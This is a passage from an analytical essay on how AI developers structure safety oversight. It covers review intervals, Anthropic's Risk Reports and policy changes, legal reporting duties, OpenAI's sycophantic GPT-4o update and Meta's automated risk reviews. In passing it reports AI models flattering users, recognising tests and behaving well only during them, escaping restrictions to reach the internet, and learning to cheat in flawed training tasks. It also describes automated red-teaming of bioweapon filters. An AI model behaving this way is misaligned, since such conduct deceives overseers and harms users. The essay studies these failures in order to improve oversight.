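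The other worry is that specialists scattered across teams may miss lessons from outside their own field. Specialists in biological weapons will probably remember what their own field has learned, whichever team they are on, but they may be less likely to learn that the cybersecurity group spent a month relying on a test that the model had identified as a test. Members of a central team can pass on such lessons in ordinary conversation, while scattered specialists need a regular meeting or a shared record.

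The events of 2026 don't clearly favour either side. OpenAI still had a separate Preparedness team in May and June, when early warnings about its agents did not lead to an adequate response. The team mainly assessed models rather than responding to warnings, but its existence evidently didn't ensure that warnings reached the right people. In September, under the new integrated arrangement, staff were still unsure whether to stop a training run after an agent had reached the internet. OpenAI's decision soon afterwards to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is more encouraging, though the company made it under heavy scrutiny.

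Better evidence would measure what safety staff accomplish before and after such a change. The two arguments suggest different results.

| What to measure | If integration helps | If dispersal weakens safety work |
|---|---|---|
| When safety staff first test a new model | Early enough to change its training | No earlier than before, or too late to change much |
| Requests to alter training or delay a release | Managers accept a larger share of them | Managers reject more, or staff stop asking |
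| Dangers that involve several subjects | Specialists assess them together | Each specialist expects another to do it |
| Lessons from older models | Testers apply them to new models | Testers drop old tests without knowing their purpose |

Some of these measures would be hard to interpret alone. A fall in requests for delay could mean that staff have become discouraged or that they fixed the problems months earlier. An outside assessor would need to read the requests and talk to the people who made them, including any who have left the company.

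OpenAI could answer part of the question more clearly with a drill. It could plant a record in one team's files of an agent escaping its restrictions, then time how long the news took to reach somebody who could stop the run. The first version of its *Preparedness Framework* made the Preparedness team responsible for safety drills. The 2025 version gave drills lower priority and favoured continuous attempts to break the company's safeguards. Those attempts can show whether an agent can escape, but not necessarily whether the person who notices will know whom to call.

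None of the accounts of OpenAI's reorganisation includes such measurements. The company also changed its monitoring and its rules for stopping work within weeks of changing its teams, so if its response to incidents improves, it will be difficult to tell which change was responsible. I would give more weight to integration if OpenAI published examples of safety staff changing a model's training before a crisis forced the change. A year of uneventful launches would persuade me much less, because serious failures may be rare under either arrangement.

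### Groups that cross company lines

Employees can also discuss safety with people at other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In its working groups, staff from competing developers try to agree on good ways to test models and manage their risks. The Forum also helped set up a safety research fund with about $10 million in initial money, a tiny amount compared with what its members spend on developing AI.

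The Forum has published reports on how to assess dangerous abilities and what a developer's safety policy should contain. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This is better evidence that members agree than that they have changed their behaviour. Outsiders can't tell from a published report whether a tester at Google now runs a better experiment because of it, and they have little way of knowing how often members use the agreement to warn one another.

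Such a warning also depends on somebody recognising the problem. Anthropic probably didn't recognise its own break-ins for months, so a promise to tell competitors about incidents could not have helped OpenAI during that time. But once a company recognises a problem, a phone call between two testers could be much faster than a published report.

The Forum's working groups resemble a community of practice in some ways. Members share a difficult problem, and people doing similar work at other companies can notice what everyone at one company takes for granted. But members attend as representatives of their employers, and a researcher who explains to a competitor how to draw out a dangerous ability may also be explaining how to build a better product. Lawyers are also cautious because competition law limits what rival companies may arrange among themselves.

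In February 2024, the US government formed a much larger group, an AI safety consortium that began with more than 200 members, including the leading developers. It set out to write guidelines for testing models and managing their risks. A group that size can give a standard wider support than four companies could, but people are less likely to admit there that a recent test was badly designed.

Other industries have gone further than AI developers in sharing their failures. American nuclear operators promptly exchange information about equipment failures through an institute they belong to, and they visit one another's plants to compare methods. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the American Petroleum Institute created a centre for offshore safety that has outside auditors assess its members' safety programmes. A power company gives away little of commercial value by telling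 others about a faulty valve. For AI developers, the nearest equivalent may be a mistake in setting up a test. OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta could have warned the others about a misconfigured test from Irregular, their shared supplier, without revealing how it trained its models.

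## How often must a model's risks be reassessed?

Periodic reviews don't depend on a launch, an accident or an observant employee, but a developer has to choose how often to hold them. A danger may go unexamined for nearly six months if reviews are that far apart, while monthly reviews may leave the reviewers no time to improve their tests.

Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, called for new tests every three months. A year later, Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest round three days late, and it extended the interval to six months. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it made the change because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test frequently when they could have been testing more thoroughly and improving their methods.

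### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It also publishes a document called a system card with each model release, but a Risk Report covers all its public models together. For each danger, the report sets out what the models can do, what protections are in place, how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify it. The company's experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve it. Outside review is required only in limited circumstances.

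If Anthropic started using a risky model internally between two reports, the later report must also explain how the company made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable given what it has learned since. Launch reviewers seldom have to do this, because their work ends when the model is released.

Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of either of two events. The first is the public release of a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is a finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those models do, either because it might act against the company's intentions or because it could automate research.

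But the 30 days run from the finding, and staff may have been using the model for some time by then. The regular reports also depend on Anthropic's judgment, since they have to cover an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that it poses significantly greater risks than the models in an earlier report. A model doing large-scale research without human involvement always counts. But if the company underestimates some other internal model, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face break-in, that model could be left out of both the regular reports and the ones in between.

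Risk Reports can also be up to 30 days out of date when they appear, because Anthropic may stop collecting information that long before publication. It introduced this rule in July 2026 so that authors would not have to sacrifice thoroughness to add last-minute developments. The report published on 14 August covered the period to 15 July. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) comments that such a gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. If reports are six months apart, the public could wait about seven months to read about a change that happened just after the last cut-off date.

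Periodic review can inform outsiders about models a developer has not released. Anthropic's 186-page August report described an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns in latest AI risk* (2026). If Anthropic had published risk analyses only when it launched models, outsiders might have learned nothing about that one.

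The same report disclosed a failure in Anthropic's bioweapon filters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters had been off in these chats for eleven months. Anthropic had activated its stronger bioweapon protections in May 2025. If the gap began no earlier than that, it was still open in February 2026, when the company published its first Risk Report. Either staff already knew about the gap, or a long review of the company's safeguards had missed it. A fixed date guarantees that a review will happen, but the review may still examine the wrong things.

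### The roadmap

Risk Reports mostly describe present dangers and protections. Anthropic publishes its plans for future protections in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with target dates. The goals are not binding, but the company reports publicly on whether it has met them, and each Risk Report must discuss any it missed. The table shows what happened to four of the goals.

| Goal | Target date | Outcome |
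|---|---|---|
| Attack its own weapons filters more effectively than outside participants in a reward scheme | 1 January 2027 | Completed early, in October 2026 |
| List what an extremely secure research environment would need, and estimate its cost | 15 May 2026 | Postponed to 30 September, then completed |
| Study how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Completed on 29 March, with no new goal to follow it |
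| Check systematically that the training and behaviour of its Claude models match their published principles | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October, partly achieved |

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes how the company built an automated system to find ways past its filters and compared it with people offered rewards for doing the same. Both worked on the same eight questions against three versions of the filters. The automated system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took a day or two, while the reward schemes had taken weeks or months. If that result holds up, Anthropic could repeat this part of its assessment far more often.

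The retired goal is harder to judge. Anthropic had planned to check a representative sample of its training data against Claude's principles. It ran the check and stopped doing it routinely after finding nothing that its existing reviews missed, which is a sensible reason to stop. But the company also acknowledges that it tested its arguments about Claude's alignment less extensively than it had intended. The goal had included a plan to audit risky internal models within a reasonable time of deployment. When it retired the goal, Anthropic (2026) promised to keep only one part, updating the public version of the principles. The five goals on its October list concern security, misuse, monitoring and public policy, and none is specifically about alignment.

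Dated goals make it easier for outsiders to see when a company has fallen behind. Williams and Freund welcome this in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, but point out that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They suggest that Anthropic could also have promised a minimum number of staff or a minimum budget for the work. An unspent budget is harder to explain away than an abandoned goal, because a company can always declare that a goal no longer matters.

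### Why Anthropic gave up its older rules

Version 3 of the policy, released in February 2026, introduced Risk Reports and the roadmap. Under earlier versions, Anthropic was supposed to pause if a model crossed a capability threshold and the company couldn't provide the stronger safeguards required. Version 3 dropped that general promise. It separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do.

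Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He thought the old rules had worked well when they set a demanding but achievable goal. For example, many departments had to cooperate to stop people from getting help with biological weapons, and a public commitment made it hard for any of them to delay the work.

At the next level, Anthropic would probably have had to protect its models from hackers backed by governments, and Karnofsky saw no way to do that in time without halting development, perhaps for years. Anthropic cites research by the think tank RAND which found that the highest standard of protection was "currently not possible". Because finding that a model had crossed the next threshold would have had such serious consequences for the company, Karnofsky felt strong pressure to conclude that its models were not yet dangerous enough to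 reach it, or that its safeguards were on track. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to remove the pressure. More frequent reviews would not have removed it, since the same people would have faced the same consequences each time.

The evidence was also less clear than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available, and more frequent reviews wouldn't speed it up.

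Finally, Karnofsky doubted that a pause by one company would help, because less careful competitors would carry on and Anthropic would lose influence over how the technology developed.

Critics reply that Anthropic had made a promise and people had relied on it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi quotes an exchange in which Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger rebuked someone for doubting when the company would stop. Hubinger cited the policy's commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if Anthropic's safety measures fell behind. Another critic, Oliver Habryka, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

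In Anthropic's defence, it had always reserved the right to revise the policy. The second version also let it lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent protections. But thezvi argues that this exception applied only after a competitor had crossed a threshold, whereas Anthropic is now willing to cross one first.

The two sides partly agree. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, and thezvi prefers an open change to a quiet breach later. They object that the company gained trust from a commitment it wasn't going to keep, which is a good reason to give less weight to its next one. Hubinger says he was only explaining where the policy's lines were and never claimed they would stay there.

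Under version 3.4, Anthropic will delay an extremely capable model if the company has a clear lead over its competitors and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay one if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards and its own are weaker. It says it might pause in other circumstances too.

Version 3 of the policy probably makes honest assessment easier, which may help Anthropic recognise risks sooner. The Next Web reports that Anthropic gave itself a worse safety verdict in August than in February. This fits Karnofsky's argument, although the models had also become more capable. But version 3 may also make Anthropic slower to act, because a company that faces milder consequences for admitting to a danger has less reason to remove it. Williams and Freund doubt that a report finding unacceptable risk would alarm the public as much as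 a pause would.

### How long does a risk go unnoticed?

A simple calculation shows how the interval between reviews affects the assessment delay. All the inputs are invented for illustration.

If a developer reviews its models every three months, a risk that arises at a random moment will wait an average of 1.5 months for the next review. If each review has an 80 per cent chance of catching the risk, an average of 0.25 reviews will miss it before one catches it. Each miss adds three months, so the average time to detection rises by 0.75 months to 2.25 months.

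Suppose the developer reviews its models only at launches, and the gaps between launches are one, one or seven months, all equally likely. The average gap is still three months, but on average seven of every nine months fall in a long gap. A risk therefore has a seven-in-nine chance of arising in a long gap, where the average wait for the next review is 3.5 months. It has a two-in-nine chance of arising in a short gap, where the average wait is half a month. The overall average wait rises from 1.5 months to about 2.8. With the same allowance for missed risks, the total is about 3.6 months.

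The general formula, where T is the gap between reviews, s is the chance that a review catches the risk, and E[ ] means the average, is:

**Average delay = E[T²] / (2E[T]) + E[T](1 − s) / s**

The first part is the wait for the next review. Long gaps count for more because the average number of risks that arise in a gap is proportional to its length, T, and those risks wait T/2 on average. The second part is the delay added by failed reviews, since (1 − s)/s is the average number of failures before a success. The formula assumes that risks arise at random times, that the length of each gap is independent of the others, and that every review has the same chance of success.

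A standing group has no such gaps, but its members may take a while to notice something. If they have a 10 per cent chance of noticing it each week, they will take about ten weeks on average, or 2.3 months.

| Design | Average delay in months |
|---|---|
| Review every three months, with an 80 per cent chance of success | 2.25 |
| Review every six months, with the same chance | 4.5 |
| Reviews at irregular launches, with the same chance | 3.6 |
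| Standing group with a 10 per cent chance each week | 2.3 |

The standing group does no better here than a review every three months. If its members were twice as likely to notice a risk each week, they would take about five weeks to notice it. If they were half as likely, perhaps because a deadline kept them from meeting, they would take more than four and a half months. So a company that sets up a group but gives it no time may do worse than one that holds reviews on a fixed schedule.

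The formula can also be used to test Anthropic's reason for extending its interval in 2024. Even a perfect review every six months would leave an average delay of three months. Reviews every three months have a shorter average delay if each catches more than two-thirds of risks. By this measure, the longer interval was an improvement only if the rushed reviews had been missing more than a third of risks.

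The formula leaves out another benefit of the longer interval, which is that reviewers with more time are more likely to design a better test. Repeating a bad test does not give them a new chance to find a problem each time. If a model recognises the test and behaves well during it, the developer may get the same reassuring result every three months until someone designs a better one.

### When risks arrive with a launch

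Launch reviews look bad in the table partly because the calculation assumes that risks arise at random times, and many don't. A new model may be able to do something that no earlier model could, and the launch review takes place just as that risk arises. The only delay then comes from reviews that miss the risk, and it averages 0.75 months with the same inputs.

Most developers will face some risks that arrive with a launch and others that arise at random. If a share p arrives with a launch, the average delay under irregular launch reviews is 0.75p + 3.58(1 − p) months, which is shorter than the standing group's 2.3 months once p is more than about 45 per cent. The choice between the two designs therefore depends heavily on what share of a company's risks arrives with launches.

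The figure may be well above 45 per cent for a company that releases a much stronger model every few months and whose customers use it as supplied, and well below that for a company that uses its models internally for months or whose customers keep building better tools around them.

A developer could roughly estimate p by listing the risks it has recognised in the past two years and noting which arrived with a new model. The estimate would probably be too high, because a company that looks hardest for risks at launches will find more of the risks that arrive with them. The developer should also count serious risks separately, because a design that finds most minor problems within a week but takes a year to find a dangerous one could still find risks quickly on average.

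### What the law requires

Developers no longer have full control over some of these intervals. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and its most demanding duties apply to frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU's *Code of Practice* is voluntary, but the underlying AI Act is binding. The table groups the main duties under each by what triggers them.

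| | Launch | Incident | Periodic |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a report on a new or substantially modified model by the time of its release | Report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, and review the safety framework every year |
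| EU *Code of Practice* | Complete a full risk assessment before release and report on the model to the EU's AI Office | Send a first report within two to 15 days of learning that the model was involved, depending on the harm | Update the report on the most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, and assess the safety framework every year |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish safety documents by the time of release | Report a safety incident within 72 hours | Review the safety framework every year |

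The incident deadlines do little to shorten the assessment delay, because they limit only how long a company may wait to report an incident once it knows of it. They would not have made Anthropic act faster while it was apparently unaware that its models had broken into other organisations' systems.

Periodic duties are more useful for that purpose because the company has to look even if it believes nothing is wrong. California's duty also covers internal use, which a report at launch can easily miss. Williams and Freund consider the contents of Anthropic's Risk Reports broadly consistent with what the state expects. But the duty is to send a summary of "any assessment" the company has made, so a developer can meet the deadline by summarizing a bad assessment of its internal models.

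Signatories must update their report within the EU's six-month limit, and sooner if they have reason to think it no longer holds. With the illustrative inputs above, a company that relied on the six-month update alone would take 4.5 months on average to recognise a risk that arose at a random time. A company may skip the update if the model's abilities, tendencies and surrounding tools have not changed. This avoids pointless work on old models, but a company could wrongly skip an update if its safety staff didn't know about new tools, as in the hypothetical case from May.

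SB 53 also makes some voluntary promises enforceable. A large developer has to follow the safety framework it publishes under the law, and each violation can cost it up to $1 million. If the framework contains a schedule for reviews, missing a review date could break the law. But Anthropic meets its legal obligations through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so missing the date for a Risk Report would embarrass the company but would not necessarily be illegal.

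## Which design notices effects on users after release?

Testers can find out whether a model can break into a computer without knowing who will use the model, but its effects on users depend on who they are, what they want from it and how long they use it. If a chatbot praises every business plan, one user may laugh and another may quit a steady job. A lonely user might enjoy talking to it for a week but see less of his friends after six months.

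Some effects are also too rare to show up in a small test. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, put that at 560,000 people. A trial with 1,000 randomly chosen users would have about an even chance of including none of them. Even if one took part, testers would struggle to tell whether the chatbot had contributed, because some people develop these symptoms anyway. The 560,000 are therefore people who may be in distress, whether or not ChatGPT contributed to it.

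### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers like those users had given a thumbs-up. People tend to like agreement, so this reward probably made the model agree more. OpenAI believes the changes together also weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

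Before the launch, the automated tests generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release focused on harm by malicious users, and flattery of ordinary users fell outside that focus. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their reactions with other users'. Those with the new version liked it and, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, were more likely to come back daily.

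OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. A standing group with authority could have required one months before the April update, without knowing anything about that update.

Staff who specialise in the model's behaviour also chatted with the new version. Some sensed something the measurements had missed and said the model felt slightly off. Accounts differ on how clear their warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found the update too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

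OpenAI launched the update because users had liked it, and later described this as "the wrong call". The Model Behavior team was a standing group, but it could only advise. With the power to delay the release, it could have taken a few days to test its concern, for instance by giving the old and new versions the same hundred bad ideas and counting how many each one praised. But even a group with that power would have launched the update if it had trusted the A/B test as much as OpenAI's decision-makers did.

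The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. When one jokingly proposed a café that served soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Staff watched the complaints and other signals for two days and had decided by Sunday that the update was a failure. That night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI needed about three days to recognise the problem and five to withdraw the update. A standing group with the power to withdraw a model might have acted on Friday's complaints, but could have saved only a day or two.

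The late-March version that OpenAI restored was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said publicly that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". In March he had received many emails from people who believed the chatbot understood them as no human had, and he had asked senior staff to look into it. But the March version was better at maths, science and coding than its predecessor, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe ChatGPT as an echo chamber for some users throughout the spring and summer. OpenAI released a less validating default model, GPT-5, in August.

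OpenAI reversed the sudden change within a week, while a milder form of the same problem lasted for months. A standing group with authority might have made the most difference with the milder problem. It could have compared both versions with one from before March, read the emails alongside the complaints, and given the company a deadline for fixing or withdrawing the March version. The right decision was less obvious than in April, because the group would have had to weigh the flattery against real improvements.

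A standing group also has to look for the relevant effects on users. OpenAI had an investigations team that searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and material exploiting children, but at the time nobody was searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

Some OpenAI employees had worried about emotional dependence since 2020, when users were becoming attached to the chatbot friends on Replika, an app that ran on OpenAI's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested the technology and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance on eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Staff argued about the risk in memos and on Slack, and OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Staff had identified the danger informally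 five years before the April update, but their discussions hadn't led to a test that the update had to pass.

### What has changed since

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would consider blocking a launch over a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality. It promised to do so even when A/B tests looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' impressions. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned to let volunteers try some models before release. This was a sensible response to what had gone wrong, though OpenAI did not say who could block a launch over a model's behaviour.

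The company took longer to add tests for other effects on users. It added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests for new models in October 2025, six months after the update and after it had already released GPT-5. On a new set of difficult conversations about mental health, the August version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 27 per cent of the time, and the October version 92 per cent. For emotional reliance, the score rose from 50 to 97 per cent.

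These gains probably overstate the improvement users experienced, because OpenAI used its own definitions of a good answer both to train the model and to grade it. Independent clinicians compared the new version with GPT-4o and found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers, depending on the subject. That is still a large improvement, although pairs of clinicians agreed on only 71 to 77 per cent of answers.

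Commercial pressure also continued. That month, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a memo that included a goal of raising daily use by 5 per cent by the end of the year. As with the April A/B test, an increase in use might mean that ChatGPT had become more useful or that some people were finding it harder to stop.

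### Studying use continuously

OpenAI had published research on emotional reliance five weeks before the sycophantic update. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) describes two studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In the first, automated classifiers searched more than three million conversations for signs such as loneliness or dependence, so that no employee had to read them. The researchers also collected 4,076 survey responses. In the second, they randomly assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT and different kinds of conversation for 28 days.

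In both studies, the heaviest users showed more signs of emotional dependence. The researchers hadn't assigned people to heavy or light use, so dependence may have caused the heavy use rather than the other way round. They also found that most conversations contained little emotion, and that a small group of heavy users accounted for a large share of the emotional ones. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), warns that averages across the whole platform may hide such a group.

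People who used the voice version briefly tended to report better well-being than those who typed, but prolonged daily use was associated with worse outcomes. If both patterns reflect real effects, testers who tried the voice version for an afternoon could reach the wrong conclusion about people who talk to it every day. Even 28 days is short for studying a habit, and neither study included people who said they were under 18.

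OpenAI had these results in March, but it admits that its research on emotional reliance wasn't yet part of the launch process in April. To train its October model to encourage relationships with real people, the company used a guide to unhealthy attachment that built on the earlier research. By then, lawsuits and press reports about users in crisis had appeared, so the research probably wasn't the only reason for the change.

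OpenAI now also looks for distress in ordinary use. Besides the figure for psychosis and mania, it estimates that 0.15 per cent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The same percentage, including some of the same people, showed possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, each share is 1.2 million people. OpenAI warns that the figures may change substantially as its methods improve.

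Rare problems are hard to count because even an accurate classifier raises many false alarms. Suppose 700 of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A classifier that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else will find 630 real cases and raise about 10,000 false alarms. A standing group could use the classifier to see whether the problem was growing, if the error rates stayed the same. The group would need a further check before acting on a flagged case.

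Some risks are visible only across several conversations. A person might describe despair on Monday and ask an apparently harmless question on Thursday. A launch test that grades one answer at a time would have found little wrong with Thursday's answer. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short, temporary notes that a model writes to carry this kind of context from one conversation to another. In the company's own tests, the notes and related training improved safe responses by 39 per cent in suicide and self-harm cases that ran across conversations. The notes are another product change that came from looking at how risk develops over time.

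Anthropic uses a broader method called Clio, which it introduced in December 2024. A model summarises conversations, software groups similar summaries, and analysts see descriptions of the groups rather than individual chats. OpenAI's researchers had to choose which emotional signs to look for, but with Clio, analysts can find uses that nobody had thought to look for. In one case, Anthropic found a network of accounts producing spam for search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, but Anthropic recognised the pattern and removed the accounts.

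Anthropic's Economic Index applies the same approach to work. The first report, in February 2025, drew on about four million conversations. By September, the share of conversations in which users handed Claude a complete task with little further discussion had risen from 27 to 39 per cent in roughly eight months. No single day's change would have given anyone a reason to start a review. Such a shift may be good or bad for users, depending partly on whether they still check the work, and it is unclear whether the finding changed Claude. A separate Anthropic study in June 2025 found that emotional conversations made up 2.9 per cent of Claude's use, again a small share that an average could easily hide.

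### When launches never stop

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year and concluded that "there’s no such thing as a “small” launch". Meta changes its products far more often. *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026) reports that Meta conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. Even 20,000 would mean about 80 every working day. Most concern products rather than new AI models, but they show how many reviews a company can have to conduct when it launches changes constantly.

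Until 2025, human reviewers at Meta had to approve changes before they reached billions of users. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, reported that internal documents described plans to automate up to 90 per cent of risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases receive an "instant decision" listing the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team would then confirm it had met those requirements. People would still review some projects, but not by default. The documents indicated that Meta was considering automating reviews even in sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people.

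Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle new and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He said people wrote the rules, and a system applied them and passed anything they didn't cover to a human reviewer. But he confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision.

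Sherman's description makes the plan sound safer than the first reports did. If every new product must delete certain data after 90 days, a computer may apply that rule more consistently than a human reviewer. But the system depends on how the product team describes its own work, and a team can't report an effect it hasn't thought of. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told Allyn and Bond that earlier self-assessments had sometimes become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. Product teams were also judged partly on how quickly they launched.

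Meta went ahead, and in October 2025 it cut more than 100 jobs in its risk team, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), which relayed a New York Times report. By March 2026, AI was doing the first review in most cases, while experts checked its accuracy and concentrated on new or serious problems. Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, wrote that manual processes should be "the fallback — not the default". He also says the system examines products during development and keeps monitoring them as they change, which would make it more like a standing group than the old review was. He calls the results clear but gives no figures for missed risks or harm to users, so outsiders can't tell whether the new system works better.

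The GPT-4o update would have been hard for a system like this to catch. OpenAI's staff expected it to be fairly subtle, so a questionnaire might well have classed it as routine. The harm also came from several changes that had each looked beneficial. A company that assesses thousands of changes separately, whether with people or software, needs somebody else to study their combined effects.

### Sudden, slow and hidden effects

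Launch reviews work best for effects that appear quickly in most users. Staff can compare the periods before and after a launch, and they can restore the previous version if needed. OpenAI could have caught the April problem before release with a better test, and its staff did catch it within days because they were watching. A developer gets the most from this design if it releases an update to a small group first and keeps reviewers on duty for a week or two after the full release. During that time, reviewers should study the model's responses as well as whether people like it.

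Slow effects are easier for a standing group to notice, provided it keeps asking the same questions. If each of ten updates makes a model 2 per cent more likely to agree with a false statement, each version may look acceptable compared with the one before, even though the tenth is much worse than the original. A launch review could also compare the new version with the original, but it would miss changes in users' habits that happen while the model stays the same. Periodic surveys can catch those changes if researchers survey the same people each time.

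To notice effects confined to a small share of users, a developer needs a standing group that deliberately looks for the people most at risk. If the well-being of 0.15 per cent of users fell by 40 points on a 100-point scale, the average for all users would fall by only 0.06 points, which nobody would notice. Researchers can study heavy users separately, as OpenAI and MIT did, and clinicians can help the researchers recognise distress. The group also needs a way to hear from families, doctors and journalists, because the people affected may not complain about a chatbot they regard as a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. Such cases can't show how common the harm is, but each one justifies an incident review, and the standing group can then search for similar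 cases.

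## How does each design decide who does safety work?

The people who study heavy users or rerun old tests often also review launches. Suppose a developer employs ten safety reviewers who each work 48 weeks a year, for a total of 480 person-weeks, and each launch review takes 40 person-weeks.

| Launches a year | Person-weeks spent on launch reviews | Person-weeks left for other safety work |
|---|---|---|
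| 6 | 240 | 240 |
| 9 | 360 | 120 |
| 12 | 480 | 0 |

With six launches to review, a standing group spends half its time watching for problems that no launch would reveal. If the number rises to twelve, the reviewers keep postponing this work because, unlike a launch review, it has no deadline and no manager waiting for an answer. They become a launch-review team without anyone deciding that they should, though the organisation chart still shows a standing group.

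Reviewers can run short of time well before the twelfth launch, because launches bunch together. If three of the six fall within the same eight weeks, reviewing them takes 120 person-weeks, but the reviewers have only 80. Even if they drop everything else, they will have to finish late or test less.

The company can avoid this by reserving time for standing work before it plans its launches. If it reserves 120 person-weeks, the reviewers can handle nine launches. A manager who wants a tenth has to hire someone, wait, or argue openly for less monitoring. Faster tests free up time only if the company doesn't respond by launching more. If reviews take half as long but there are 24 launches instead of 12, the reviewers still have no time left.

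A company that relies only on triggered reviews can instead borrow people from their usual jobs when an event occurs. In a quiet year this is cheaper than employing ten specialists, and in a crisis it may bring in far more than ten people. But they return to those jobs afterwards, and nobody is assigned to a problem that hasn't triggered a review.

Anthropic ran short of reviewers in the spring of 2026 because of training rather than launches. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company was building reinforcement learning environments, or training tasks, faster than it could check them. A badly designed task can teach a model to cheat. Software flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to judge each one.

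In April Anthropic froze changes to these environments for about a month. Staff rebuilt the review process, and the people who had made the environments helped test and repair them. They flagged more than a tenth of the environments then in use, and each repaired one needed a new certificate before it could return to training. Anthropic also found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings as false alarms and left flawed environments in training too long. It doesn't say whether those reviewers were overworked, but a long queue makes such mistakes more likely.

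### Volunteers and "ethics owners"

Before most AI developers had safety policies, researchers interviewed people at technology companies who did work similar to safety work, usually under the name of ethics or responsible AI. In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) studied "ethics owners", the Silicon Valley employees responsible for handling ethical problems. These employees had to work among colleagues who assumed that talented engineers could work out ethics for themselves, that technology could fix most problems, and that the market limited what a company could do. These assumptions would have made it hard for an ethics owner to argue that a product shouldn't exist.

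In *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, Rakova and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations. Companies commonly acted only after outside pressure, such as bad publicity or the prospect of regulation. Much of the work fell to people who did it on top of their official jobs, and their employers often had no good way to measure or reward it.

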